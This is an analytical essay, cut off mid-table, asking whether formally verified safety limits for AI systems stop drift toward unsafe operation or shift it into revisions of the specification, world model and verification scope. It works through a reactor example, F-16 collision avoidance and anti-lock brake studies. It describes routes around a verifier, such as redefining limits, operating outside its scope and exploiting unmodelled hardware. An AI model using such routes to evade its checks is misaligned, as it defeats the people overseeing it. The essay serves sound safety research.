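# Whether a verified safety constraint ends drift toward the boundary of safe operation or moves it into the definition of what counts as safe

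## What drift is and what a verified constraint is

Drift is the gradual movement of an organisation's work toward an unsafe state through steps that each look acceptable at the time. For example, a crew skips a check that has never caught anything, or a manager trims the maintenance budget after a quiet year. Nothing goes wrong, so the new practice becomes normal, and the next shortcut starts from there. The idea comes from safety science, which studies how power stations, chemical plants, ships and aircraft fail. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who studied industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory, developed its best-known version.

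The idea of a verified constraint comes from computer science, where formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or machine meets a written requirement, given a written description of its surroundings. Engineers already verify some aircraft and robot controllers this way, and a group of AI researchers wants to extend the method to AI systems powerful enough to do serious harm. Verification could end drift because it makes a limit exact and lets a computer check every action against it. But the limit is exact only relative to what people wrote down, and people can rewrite it, so verification might instead move the drift into the definition of what counts as safe.

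### Rasmussen's model of migration

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) wanted to replace explanations that blame accidents on human error, which he thought taught people very little. Accident reviews blame human error in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Rasmussen did not dispute that figure, but he objected that workers depart from written instructions all the time, because whoever writes an instruction for one task cannot foresee when several tasks will compete for a worker's time. Civil servants can disrupt an office without striking by following every rule exactly. Even operators in nuclear power stations, whose work is very tightly prescribed, modify their procedures. An investigator can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule and still not know why the disaster happened.

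Rasmussen proposed mapping the forces on people's behaviour instead. Any job leaves people choices about the order of the steps, the timing, the tools, and how carefully to do the parts that nobody inspects. These choices make up a space of possible ways to work, enclosed by three boundaries. The company fails economically beyond the first, the workload is more than people will accept beyond the second, and the work is unsafe beyond the third, which he called the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. An accident may follow if the work crosses this third boundary and can't return.

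Inside the space, people vary how they work as conditions change from day to day. Rasmussen likened these variations to Brownian movement, the random motion of molecules in a gas. Two gradients give the variations a direction. Managers press for lower cost, which moves work away from economic failure, and workers find methods that take less effort, which moves it away from overload. Variations that save money or effort without visible harm tend to stick. These pressures leave only one side of the space to move toward, so Rasmussen concluded that work will very likely migrate systematically toward the safety boundary, even though nobody wants an accident.

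Rasmussen meant the comparison with gases seriously. A physicist can predict where a gas will go from the pressures and the walls, without following each molecule. Rasmussen hoped accident researchers could likewise predict the direction of drift from the gradients and the boundaries, without knowing who will take which shortcut on which day.

The boundaries differ, though. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a Surfing Complexity blog post, reads Rasmussen's diagram as showing that work generally doesn't reach the economic and workload boundaries, because the natural pressure pushes away from them. One might add that both give plenty of warning, since losses show up in the accounts and people feel exhaustion the same evening, while the safety boundary gives no comparable warning.

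Safety campaigns oppose the cost pressure and keep some distance between normal work and the boundary. Rasmussen drew them as a counter-gradient. Their effect lasts only as long as somebody keeps applying them, which is why he thought the struggle for a good "safety culture" would never end. Under these opposing pressures, people come to treat a certain line as the limit, called the perceived boundary. The true boundary, where operation actually becomes unsafe, lies further out, and its exact position may be unknown. Rasmussen called the gap between the two the error margin.

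Engineers can try to widen that gap by improving the equipment, but Rasmussen expected people to use up much of the gain. He cited research on anti-lock car brakes and separate bicycle paths in which road users' behaviour offset the improvement. If the redesigned system loses control more abruptly than the old one did, the improvement can leave everyone less safe than before.

Rasmussen's model is a diagram without numbers, and he gave no rate of migration or estimate of how many organisations migrate. His evidence comes largely from court reports on disasters, among them the chemical accidents at Bhopal and Flixborough and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. This selection favours organisations that were heading for disaster. He also reported field studies by a group at Berkeley of organisations that stayed highly reliable, including aircraft carrier crews. Those studies are hard to reconcile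 with any claim that migration is inevitable. The fair reading is that pressure to reduce cost and effort produces a persistent tendency to migrate, which some organisations manage to resist.

### Why the safety boundary is hard to see

Part of the explanation is defence in depth. Designers of hazardous systems use several independent safeguards so that no single fault or mistake can cause a catastrophe. This works, but it also hides failures, because when one safeguard fails, the others still hold and the plant carries on as usual.

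Suppose a plant has two independent safeguards, each out of action one per cent of the time. A dangerous disturbance gets past both once in 10,000 occasions. If a technician leaves one safeguard switched off after a repair, the chance rises a hundredfold, to one in 100, but the plant runs exactly as it did the day before and no gauge moves. If leaving it off made the repair faster, the technician has also learned a quicker way to do repairs.

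Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, written soon after the stock-market crash of October 1987, compared this with driving through Paris at rush hour. Drivers there survive because they see the effects of their mistakes immediately and correct them. Workers in a plant with layered defences don't see the effects of their errors right away, so the errors accumulate unnoticed until one more fault triggers an accident. He concluded that shortening the time an error goes undiscovered would do more for safety than reducing the number of errors. He also noted that a separate risk-management programme has no visible results to show when it succeeds, so it is among the first things a company cuts under economic pressure.

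Each person's boundary is also invisible because it depends on what other people have done. Whether a mechanic can safely leave a valve unchecked depends on whether somebody in another department has disabled the alarm behind it. If somebody has, the boundary has moved even though the mechanic's work has not changed, and probably nobody has told the mechanic.

Rasmussen's illustration was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British roll-on/roll-off ferry, which vehicles drive onto at one end and off at the other. On 6 March 1987 it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, then flooded and capsized. According to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), the British government's page on the accident, 193 people died.

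Rasmussen drew the causes as a tree that spans many different offices. One set of branches concerns the ship's stability. It includes equipment that the shipyard added, the designers' stability analysis, the routine overloading of trucks by haulage companies, and excess numbers of passengers. Another set concerns how the ship docked. It includes the design of the berths at Calais and Zeebrugge, the decision to transfer the ship to Zeebrugge, the company's standing orders and time pressure, the captain's planning, and the crew's working patterns and unsafe rules of thumb. These people worked in ship design, harbour design, cargo, passenger management, scheduling and vessel operation, and each was trying to do a local job cheaply. An analyst who can see the whole tree can easily identify the fatal combination, but Rasmussen wrote that the people making the decisions "very likely will not see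 the wood for the trees".

He also argued that in such cases the accident is already waiting for its release. If some extra precaution had blocked the act that set it off, another act would very likely have done so at another time. That is a claim about events that did not happen, and one accident cannot establish it. The tree does support the weaker claim that no single person at the ferry company could have said how close the ship was to the boundary, and that is enough here.

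### The parts of a verified constraint

Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to make the boundaries explicit and visible to the people working near them. Formal verification offers an extreme form of explicit boundary, written in mathematics. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most developed proposal for AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose contributors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous AI system, since testers may miss the failure that matters, and that developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee produced by three components.

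The specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For a self-driving car, it might be a rulebook covering collisions, lanes and speeds.

The world model is a mathematical description of how actions lead to outcomes, and the specification is checked against it. The car's rulebook forbids collisions, but predicting whether a given manoeuvre leads to one requires a model of roads, weather, brakes and other drivers.

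The verifier is the procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, and a proof short enough for a person to read and check is at level 10. They regard only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees.

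In the formal definition of such a guarantee, π is the AI system's policy, the rule that turns everything the system has observed and done so far into its next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no collision ever occurs. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a range that people have declared permissible.

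The only world in ψ(π, m) is the model m, so the guarantee holds relative to the specification and the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues say plainly. They also show how to discount the guarantee for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets an n-step specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error per step, that floor is about 37 per cent. If the chance of error per step is one in 100,000, the floor is about 99 per cent. The proof is the same in both cases, and the floors differ only because of the model's accuracy, which the proof cannot establish.

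Dalrymple and colleagues answer this worry by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them. That seems right, and Rasmussen had made a similar point about industrial plants. He described a plant's risk analysis as a theoretical construct that relates a plant model, and a number of assumptions about operation and maintenance, to a risk figure. Once the authorities accept a plant on the strength of that figure, he argued, the assumptions become preconditions for safe operation, and the operators should monitor them for as long as the plant runs. He complained that in practice designers did not write the documents for operators, and operating managers could not use them. Dalrymple and colleagues would have computers do the monitoring. The system would check for signs that the world model is inaccurate and,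 if it found any, hand over to a trustworthy backup.

The scope is easy to overlook because it is not one of their three components. It is the set of systems, actions and conditions that must pass the verifier, and somebody has to choose it. In the self-driving example, the full rulebook applies in a defined set of scenarios, and a smaller core specification applies outside them. A car driven by a human might fall under neither.

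The specification, world model and scope together fix the verified envelope, which is all the behaviour that they permit. Safety researchers already use "envelope" in another sense. Surfing Complexity explains that the systems-safety researcher David Woods writes of a competence envelope by analogy with an aircraft's flight envelope, the range of speeds and altitudes within which it flies properly. A flight envelope depends on the aircraft itself, and a pilot who leaves it may stall. A verified envelope depends on how the specification, world model and scope are written, so it may lie well inside the true boundary of safe operation or extend past it, and the proof is equally valid either way. The distance between the verified envelope and the true boundary is the margin.

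### A reactor as the running example

In some chemical reactors, the reaction gives off heat. That heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off more, and a cooling system carries the heat away. Above a certain temperature the cooling cannot keep up, and the reactor heats itself faster and faster. Engineers call this thermal runaway, and it can destroy the vessel. Below that temperature, a hotter reactor makes more product per hour, so its owners have a reason to run it hotter.

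Without a verifier, the plant's operators start at an average of 330 °C and raise the setting by 2 °C every three months. They do not know that runaway begins at an average of 370 °C. The first nineteen increases go well, and each looks like evidence that the operators had been too cautious. After five years, when the plant has its longest record of safe running, the twentieth increase takes the average to 370 °C. This is drift in Rasmussen's sense, simplified to a single gradient.

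Now let an AI controller run the same reactor behind a verifier. The specification requires the hottest point in the vessel to stay at or below 350 °C. Sensors and controls work with the average temperature, so the verifier needs a link between the two, and the world model supplies it: the hottest point is at most 10 °C above the average. The scope covers every temperature setting that the controller chooses for this reactor. Write S for the limit in the specification and h for the allowance for hot spots in the world model. The highest average that passes the verifier is then

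L = S − h = 350 − 10 = 340 °C.

The verified envelope consists of all operation at an average of 340 °C or less. Write B for the true boundary, 370 °C. The margin is

M = B − L = 370 − 340 = 30 °C.

Engineers chose S and h and can look them up. B depends on the chemistry and the cooling, and nobody at the plant knows it, so nobody can calculate M. The managers may feel sure they have some room to spare, and they do, but they don't know whether it is 30 degrees or 3.

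If the controller requests 341 °C, the request fails. The managers would still like 345 °C, and they can get it without defeating the verifier or falsifying a proof, because L depends on things that people wrote. They could raise S to 355, cut h to 5, or arrange for some of the running to happen under settings that the controller does not choose. Any of these changes might be justified. For example, new measurements might show that hot spots never exceed the average by more than 5 °C.

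The rest of this discussion uses "relocation" for the claim that pressure blocked at a verified limit goes into changing the verified envelope. In the reactor, the verified constraint has ended the drift if S, h and the scope change only when someone learns something about the reactor that warrants it. It has relocated the drift if a series of small revisions, each with a respectable reason, raises the permitted average from 340 °C toward 370 °C. The controller would comply with its limit at every stage, and the proof would be as sound at 370 °C as it was at 340 °C.

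## How a verified limit stops drift inside the model

The reactor's operators drifted because they judged each increase by the one before it. A verifier compares every request with the same fixed limit, however long the plant has run without trouble. The strongest argument that a hard limit removes drift is a mathematical proof that relies on this difference.

Proof by induction establishes that something is true at every step of an endless sequence by showing that it is true at the start and that whenever it is true at one step, it is still true at the next. For the reactor, take the safe set to be all average temperatures at or below 340 °C. The reactor starts inside the set, at 330 °C, and the verifier passes a step only if the step ends inside the set. The reactor therefore remains in the safe set after any number of permitted steps.

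The proof does not depend on who chooses the steps or why, so the same check applies to a tired operator, a manager chasing a bonus and a controller that searches millions of settings. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise argue that a guarantee about an AI system holds however its developers produced it, even if nobody can interpret its inner workings.

The operators without a verifier were also using a kind of induction. They started at a safe temperature and assumed that adding 2 °C to any safe temperature gives another safe temperature. This was true for the first nineteen steps and false for the twentieth, and they could not tell the twentieth from the others. The verifier does not need this assumption because it checks the temperature at the end of each step.

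### A barrier rule for the reactor

A plain check at 340 °C works if the reactor follows the controller's commands exactly. Real equipment overshoots, so control engineers often also use barrier rules, which limit how fast a system may approach a boundary. In the version used here, each step may cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance to 340 °C.

Write Tₙ for the average temperature after n steps and Dₙ = 340 − Tₙ for the distance that remains. The rule is

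Tₙ₊₁ − Tₙ ≤ Dₙ / 5, which means Dₙ₊₁ ≥ 0.8 × Dₙ.

If the remaining distance is positive now, it stays positive after the next step. It starts at 10 °C, so after n steps it is at least 10 × 0.8ⁿ, which gets very small but never reaches zero. The table compares a controller that always takes the largest permitted step with the operators, who had no verifier and added 2 °C each time.

| Steps taken | No verifier | Barrier rule |
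|---|---|---|
| 0 | 330 °C | 330 °C |
| 1 | 332 °C | 332 °C |
| 2 | 334 °C | 333.6 °C |
| 3 | 336 °C | 334.9 °C |
| 10 | 350 °C | 338.9 °C |
| 20 | 370 °C (runaway) | 339.9 °C |

The first step is the same in both columns. After that, the barrier rule shrinks every step, and the reactor settles just below the limit. Work still migrates, as Rasmussen's model predicts, and the owners get nearly all the heat the limit allows. But the migration stops 30 °C short of runaway, and more years of pressure do not bring the reactor any closer.

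The arithmetic also shows how the proof can fail. Suppose the heater can overshoot each request by up to 0.1 °C. In the worst case, the remaining distance then falls to 0.8 × Dₙ − 0.1 at each step, and the temperature creeps up to about 340.5 °C. Subtracting 0.1 °C from every permitted step fixes this, though the controller then has to aim slightly downward when it is very close to the limit. The proof now covers any overshoot up to 0.1 °C, but it doesn't apply if the engineers underestimated how far the heater can overshoot.

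A controller must also always have a permitted step to take. The reactor's controller always has one, because it can hold the temperature or lower it. An aircraft in a steep dive fifty metres above the ground has not crashed yet, but nothing the pilot does will save it. The safe set must therefore include only states from which there is still a way to stay safe.

### Why a known limit may beat a wide margin

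Rasmussen proposed making boundaries explicit and visible, which he expected to help production as well as safety. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring excessive margins, which "are likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways ...".

Suppose the reactor company had no verifier and simply told its operators to stay below 320 °C. The instruction is very cautious, nobody explains where it came from, and operators find that 322 °C does no harm. Soon they treat it as a formality, and nobody can predict how far past it they will go. The verified limit lets them run 20 °C hotter, up to 340 °C, but no further. Which plant is safer depends on whether 340 °C is the right limit, and Rasmussen's "may" allows for that. He offered no data comparing the two arrangements.

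He also wanted people to learn, by working near a visible boundary, how the system behaves there and how to recover from a mistake. A verifier that blocks every bad request gives operators no such practice, which matters when the verifier is out of service.

Rasmussen's reading of past disasters gives the best historical support for the claim that a verified constraint ends drift. He wrote that most of the recent major accidents in large industrial systems appeared to come from operating outside the predicted preconditions for safety, under heavy competitive pressure. If he was right, a verifier enforcing the conditions designers had already worked out would have blocked those operations, even if nobody knew exactly where the true boundary was. Rasmussen thought risk analysts could state such preconditions for power stations and process plants, where the hazard is well defined and the parts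 are tightly coupled. He considered doing so for less structured work an open research problem, so the claim fits a reactor much better than a ferry company.

A verifier can also check combinations of actions that no individual sees. For example, a mechanic might leave a valve unchecked while another department has disabled the backup alarm. If both actions have to pass the same verifier, a rule requiring either a checked valve or a working alarm blocks whichever action comes second, even if neither person knows about the other. This would address much of the problem Rasmussen found in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, but only if the verifier covered all the offices involved.

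Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system can satisfy its specification completely, arguing that complete satisfaction relieves optimisation pressure. An instruction to make the reactor as safe as possible has no end point, so a powerful optimiser could always look for a slightly higher safety score, including by exploiting errors in how the score is calculated. If the instruction is instead to keep the hottest point at or below 350 °C, a reactor at 345 °C satisfies it fully and one at 300 °C satisfies it no better, so the controller gains nothing by pushing further on the safety requirement. The argument applies only to pressure from the safety goal, and the owners' interest in more output remains.

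Finally, cost pressure drives drift partly because safety work itself costs money. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that developers would presumably have to pay for thorough testing again for every new AI system, which tempts them to cut corners. Once a good specification and scalable verification methods exist, checking one more system should be much cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing costs 20 per system, while verification costs 100 to set up plus 1 per system. Testing is far cheaper for one system, but verification is cheaper for six or more. For twenty systems, testing costs 400 and verification costs 120.

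Dalrymple and colleagues claim this saving only for some approaches, and say that producing such guarantees even for fairly simple software currently takes specialists a lot of work. The saving also depends on reuse. A second reactor with a different vessel would need its own measurement of hot spots, which would add to the cost.

### Trains and fighter aircraft

Automatic train protection is a hard limit with much the same structure as the barrier rule. Equipment on the train applies the brakes if the train exceeds the highest speed from which it could still stop before the next point it must not pass. A train that can slow by half a metre per second every second needs 1,600 metres to stop from 144 km/h, 400 metres from 72 km/h and 100 metres from 36 km/h, so the permitted speed falls as the remaining distance shrinks. The driver can choose any speed below that limit. The limit also depends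 on the assumed braking rate, and if wet rails halve the train's actual rate, it needs twice the distance to stop.

The US Air Force has published figures for a similar limit on its F-16 fighters. Their pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground, which aviators call controlled flight into terrain. They may be disoriented, focused on something else, or unconscious. Mayer's *Symposium presents case study in saving lives*, an Air Force article from before the system entered service, put the losses from such crashes since 1979 at 87 aircraft and 69 lives. That is two or three aircraft a year. These crashes accounted for about 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and 26 per cent of aircraft losses, according to an Air Force estimate in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF to Begin Fielding F-16 Collision Avoidance System*.

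The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System uses a digital terrain map and the aircraft's position and velocity to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If it predicts a collision, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull it up without waiting for the pilot. The Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, it has since saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and it can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions.

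The 98 per cent is an estimate of what the system can do, and the count of rescues comes from the laboratory that developed it, so both figures need some care. A proper before-and-after study would compare crashes per flying hour in aircraft with the system to the earlier rate. Figures from the changeover period are also noisy. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes of this type in November and December 2014, when installation had only just begun, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

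The rescues are still persuasive, because in some of them it is clear what would have happened without the automatic system. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from above three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. He could not respond, and the system pulled the aircraft up.

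This case is weaker evidence about drift because the engineers had to adjust the limit before they could use it. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes changes since 2010 to the predicted trajectories, automatic recoveries and altitude buffers, meant to protect the aircraft in more situations while interrupting pilots less often. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up when they were in no danger would be a nuisance. The engineers were revising what this report calls the verified envelope, and they had good reasons to do so.

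The other feature is that no pilot wants the crash that lies beyond the limit. Once the engineers had cut the unnecessary interventions, nobody had much to gain from loosening the limit. The same is broadly true of train drivers and red signals. The reactor's managers, however, would make more product at 345 °C. The F-16 is good evidence that a hard limit prevents what it blocks, but much weaker evidence that people will leave a limit alone when they would gain by moving it.

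### What drivers did with better brakes

People can also use up a safety improvement without changing the limit, by adjusting whatever they still control. Rasmussen's examples included radar, which he named without details, and anti-lock brakes, which keep a car's wheels from locking under hard braking so the driver can still steer.

Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes a 1938 version of the idea from the psychologists Gibson and Crooks. They argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because the driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same margin in proportion to it. For example, a driver who keeps 75 metres clear when the car needs 50 metres to stop would keep only 60 metres clear if new brakes cut the stopping distance to 40.

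In the best-known test, described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to taxis with and without anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on behaviour in 1985 and 1986. Vrolix reports that the taxis were otherwise identical, and that those with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where somebody had to swerve or brake to avoid a collision. Over a further year at the same company, accidents did not differ in number or severity overall, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

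Vrolix's review includes other, similar evidence. On the road between Oslo and its airport, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 90 km/h, those gaps are 55 and 70 metres.

American researchers found less evidence that drivers adapt to anti-lock brakes. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) tested whether drivers with the brakes went faster, which might explain why the brakes had disappointed in the United States. One earlier analysis had found 24 per cent fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads, but 28 per cent more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. The researchers used laser speed guns and cameras on overpasses at four Ohio highway sites, recorded nearly 10,000 number plates, and checked vehicle records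 to identify which cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but none of the differences was significant, and the researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting in real-world driving.

That conclusion is stronger than the study supports. The Ohio team measured speed on divided highways in daylight. They did not measure cornering or following distance, where the Munich and Oslo drivers had changed, and could not assign drivers to cars at random. But not every disappointing accident figure indicates risk-taking. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women driving cars with anti-lock brakes, and suspected that the way the brakes worked kept some people from benefiting.

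The two sets of results may be more compatible than they seem. Rasmussen thought drivers respond to how the car feels near the point where they would lose control, not to an abstract amount of risk. If so, they should adapt only when they notice a difference. Mazzae and colleagues describe a test-track experiment in which drivers who had practised hard braking with the new brakes drove faster, while drivers who had only heard an explanation did not drive significantly faster. In a national telephone survey, 18 per cent of drivers did not know whether their own car had the new brakes. Munich taxi drivers would probably have found out quickly because they drove all day.

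People do adapt, at least sometimes. Defenders of verified limits can reply that anti-lock brakes made the car more capable but left speed and distance to the driver. A device that refused to let an Oslo taxi come within 2.8 seconds of the car ahead would have kept its driver from using the better brakes to follow more closely. The barrier rule is like that device because it limits the temperature itself, which the operators would otherwise raise.

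I find this reply convincing for the quantity under the limit, and less so for everything around it.

 

Operators who trust the 340 °C limit may inspect the cooling system less often. If the cooling deteriorates, runaway might begin at 350 °C instead of 370 °C. That would shrink the margin from 30 °C to 10 °C, even if no request ever exceeded the limit.

Vrolix describes the same kind of trust in studies of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set time gap behind the vehicle in front. The systems of that period could not detect stationary objects. Although researchers had told them about this limitation, drivers using the system in one simulator study reacted too late to a stationary queue and hit it more often than unassisted drivers. In another study, four of twelve drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. Drivers relied on the system even in cases that its designers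 had not covered.

### What the proof needs in order to hold

The verifier has to be sound, meaning that it never passes a step that breaks the specification in the world model. Small error rates matter because a controller can keep proposing steps. If a verifier wrongly passes one unsafe step in 10,000, a controller that tries 10,000 different unsafe steps has about a 63 per cent chance of getting one through. Soundness is fairly easy to achieve where the verifier checks a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people can trust the checker without understanding the proof or the system it concerns.

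Every step must also go through the verifier. The induction covers only permitted steps, so it doesn't cover a technician who opens a steam valve by hand without submitting that step. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite formally verified systems that hackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had not described.

Finally, the specification, the world model and the scope have to stay as they were. The induction used 340 °C at every step. Suppose instead that the limit can change, and write Lₙ for its value at step n. If people only ever raise it, each step of the argument still goes through:

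Tₙ₊₁ ≤ Lₙ ≤ Lₙ₊₁.

If someone raises the limit above 340 °C, the reactor can exceed that temperature and still comply at every step. Lowering the limit is harder. If someone cuts it to 335 °C while the reactor is running at 339 °C, the reactor is immediately in breach and has to cool down before the proof can apply again.

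## Why pressure on the limit remains

The proof by induction that the reactor stays at or below 340 °C assumes that nobody changes the limit. Whether that assumption holds depends partly on what someone would gain by changing the limit. Economists measure this gain with a shadow price, which is what relaxing a limit by one unit would be worth to the people it constrains.

### The price of one more degree

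Suppose the reactor's profit, in thousands of pounds a day, is

P(x) = 2x − 0.01x²,

where x is the number of degrees by which the average temperature exceeds 300 °C. The 2x stands for the extra product from hotter running. The 0.01x² stands for costs that climb faster and faster with temperature, such as energy, wear and spoiled product. At 340 °C, x is 40 and the plant earns 80 − 16 = 64, or £64,000 a day.

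The gain from one more degree is the slope of this curve, 2 − 0.02x. At 340 °C the slope is 1.2, so the shadow price of the limit is about £1,200 a day per degree. Five more degrees would raise profit to £69,750 a day, an increase worth about £2.1 million a year.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange devised a method that gives the same answer. Remove the limit, and instead charge the managers a price λ for every degree above 340 °C. They then try to maximise

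2x − 0.01x² − λ(x − 40).

The managers' best temperature is where the slope of this expression is zero, so 2 − 0.02x − λ = 0. At a price of 0.5 they would choose x = 75, which is 375 °C. At a price of 1.2 they would choose x = 40, the same temperature the limit would have imposed. That price of 1.2 is called the Lagrange multiplier and equals the shadow price. If the managers would have stayed below the limit anyway, the multiplier is zero.

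The limit is S − h, so the managers gain £1,200 a day for each degree they add to the specification S or cut from the hot-spot allowance h. They can also gain by changing the scope of verification. If the plant runs one day in ten at 350 °C under settings that the verifier does not check, the average gain is £1,100 a day.

At 370 °C, where runaway begins, one more degree still appears to be worth £600 a day, because the curve takes no account of runaway and does not peak until 400 °C. A manager who knew that runaway begins at 370 °C would not want to operate there. For a manager who did not know this, the incentive to raise the limit weakens gradually but continues past 370 °C.

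A verified limit may even increase the pressure, because its cost can be calculated. Accountants can work out to the pound how much money a limit of exactly 340 °C costs, which nobody could do for a vague instruction to run the reactor prudently. The software that chooses the settings may produce the figure as a by-product.

### Six increases of 5 °C

The limit is 30 °C below the true boundary, so six increases of 5 °C would use up the margin. The table gives an invented history in which the managers propose these increases one at a time.

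| New limit | Reason for the change | Extra profit a year | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 °C | New measurements show that hot spots are at most 5 °C above the average | £2.1 million | 25 °C |
| 350 °C | A thousand batches at 345 °C went well | £1.9 million | 20 °C |
| 355 °C | Better sensors need a smaller allowance for error | £1.7 million | 15 °C |
| 360 °C | A similar plant abroad runs at 360 °C | £1.6 million | 10 °C |
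| 365 °C | A thousand batches at 360 °C went well | £1.4 million | 5 °C |
| 370 °C | Consultants find the original calculation too cautious | £1.2 million | 0 °C |

The managers can calculate only the profit column. Each reason in the table could be true.

Pressure on the limit remains partly because of which reasons reach the committee that approves changes. Engineers who looked equally hard in both directions might find as many reasons to lower the limit as to raise it. But raising it by 5 °C would earn the company £2.1 million a year, and lowering it by 5 °C would cost about £2.3 million a year, so the company will probably pay for more of the studies that could support an increase. The limit would then rise even if the committee approved only honest, well-supported changes.

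The uneventful batches are weaker evidence than they seem. If each batch at 340 °C had a 0.3 per cent chance of ending in failure, the chance that a thousand batches would all go well would be about 5 per cent (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). A thousand uneventful batches therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below roughly 0.3 per cent a batch. At one batch a day, that rate would give about two chances in three of a failure within a year. To bring the bound down to about 1 per cent a year by counting batches alone, the plant would need 300 uneventful years.

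That bound also applies only to 340 °C. In this example, the thousand batches would have gone equally well whether runaway began at 346 °C or at 400 °C, so they cannot show which is true. The engineers need to understand the chemistry and the cooling to say anything about 345 °C.

The risk of each increase can grow as the record of success gets longer. Suppose the engineers know that 340 °C is safe, think runaway is equally likely to begin anywhere between 340 and 400 °C, and raise the limit 5 °C at a time. The first increase has a 5 in 60 chance of reaching the runaway temperature, about 8 per cent. If five increases go well, runaway must begin between 365 and 400 °C, and the sixth has a 5 in 35 chance, about 14 per cent. These figures depend on the engineers' starting guess. If they thought the boundary might be hundreds of degrees away, early successes could justify more confidence.

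A real reactor would usually show warning signs, such as cooling valves sitting almost fully open or the temperature taking longer to settle after a disturbance. An engineer who studied these signs could learn more from a few batches at 345 °C than from a count of thousands. But people might not look for them, because the proposal for the next increase needs only the count.

### When the pressure disappears

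The pressure disappears if the limit no longer binds. Suppose the price of the product falls and daily profit becomes 0.8x − 0.01x². The best temperature is then 340 °C, so the shadow price is zero and the managers have no reason to ask for a higher limit. If the product's price rises and profit becomes 3x − 0.01x², the shadow price at 340 °C is £2,200 a day, nearly twice the original figure. A company could adopt a limit in a bad year, when nobody objects, and find it expensive in a good one, so a few years without objections do not show that the limit will stay free of pressure.

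The pressure also has no effect if changing the limit costs more than it yields. If a regulator demands a £5 million study before any change, an increase of 5 °C pays for the study in less than two and a half years, so the company will probably buy it. A fixed cost deters small changes more than large ones, because a single increase of 30 °C would bring in about £9.9 million a year and pay for the study in about six months.

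Pressure on the limit can also do some good. The company could afford to spend up to roughly that £2.1 million a year on cooling good enough to make 345 °C as safe as 340 °C is now, which would move the true boundary outward and keep the margin. Whether it does so depends on relative prices, and a new report is often cheaper than a new cooling system.

### A model of complying and redefining

Governments face a similar choice when a treaty limits their borrowing. A government's deficit is the amount by which its spending exceeds its revenue in a year. Under the European Union's Stability and Growth Pact, in force since 1998, a member state's deficit should not be more than 3 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces in a year.

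*Good, Bad or Ugly* (Milesi-Ferretti, International Monetary Fund working paper, 2000; Journal of Public Economics, 2004) presents a formal model of how a government responds to a fiscal rule. The government cares less about the future than society does, so it borrows too much, which is why a rule might help. But the rule applies to the measured deficit, which the government can make differ from the true one through creative accounting. The government therefore weighs the cost of complying against the chance of being caught, which depends on how much creative accounting it uses and how transparent the budget is.

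Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt*, turned the idea into a simpler version that they could test. Suppose a government wants its debt to rise by 5 per cent of GDP this year, and the limit on the deficit is 3 per cent. The unwanted 2 points can go three ways. The government can give up u points of borrowing, openly exceed the limit by v points, or borrow w points through accounts that do not count towards the deficit. Each choice has a cost that grows with the square of the amount:

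cost = a·u² + b·v² + c·w², with u + v + w = 2.

Here a reflects how much the government suffers from borrowing less than it wants, b the penalty for breaking the rule, and c the damage to its reputation if people discover the hidden borrowing. The split with the smallest total loss has a·u = b·v = c·w. If these products were unequal, the government could reduce its loss by shifting a little from the option with the larger product to one with a smaller product. The table shows four cases.

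| Case (a, b, c) | Gives up | Breaks openly | Hides | Debt rises by |
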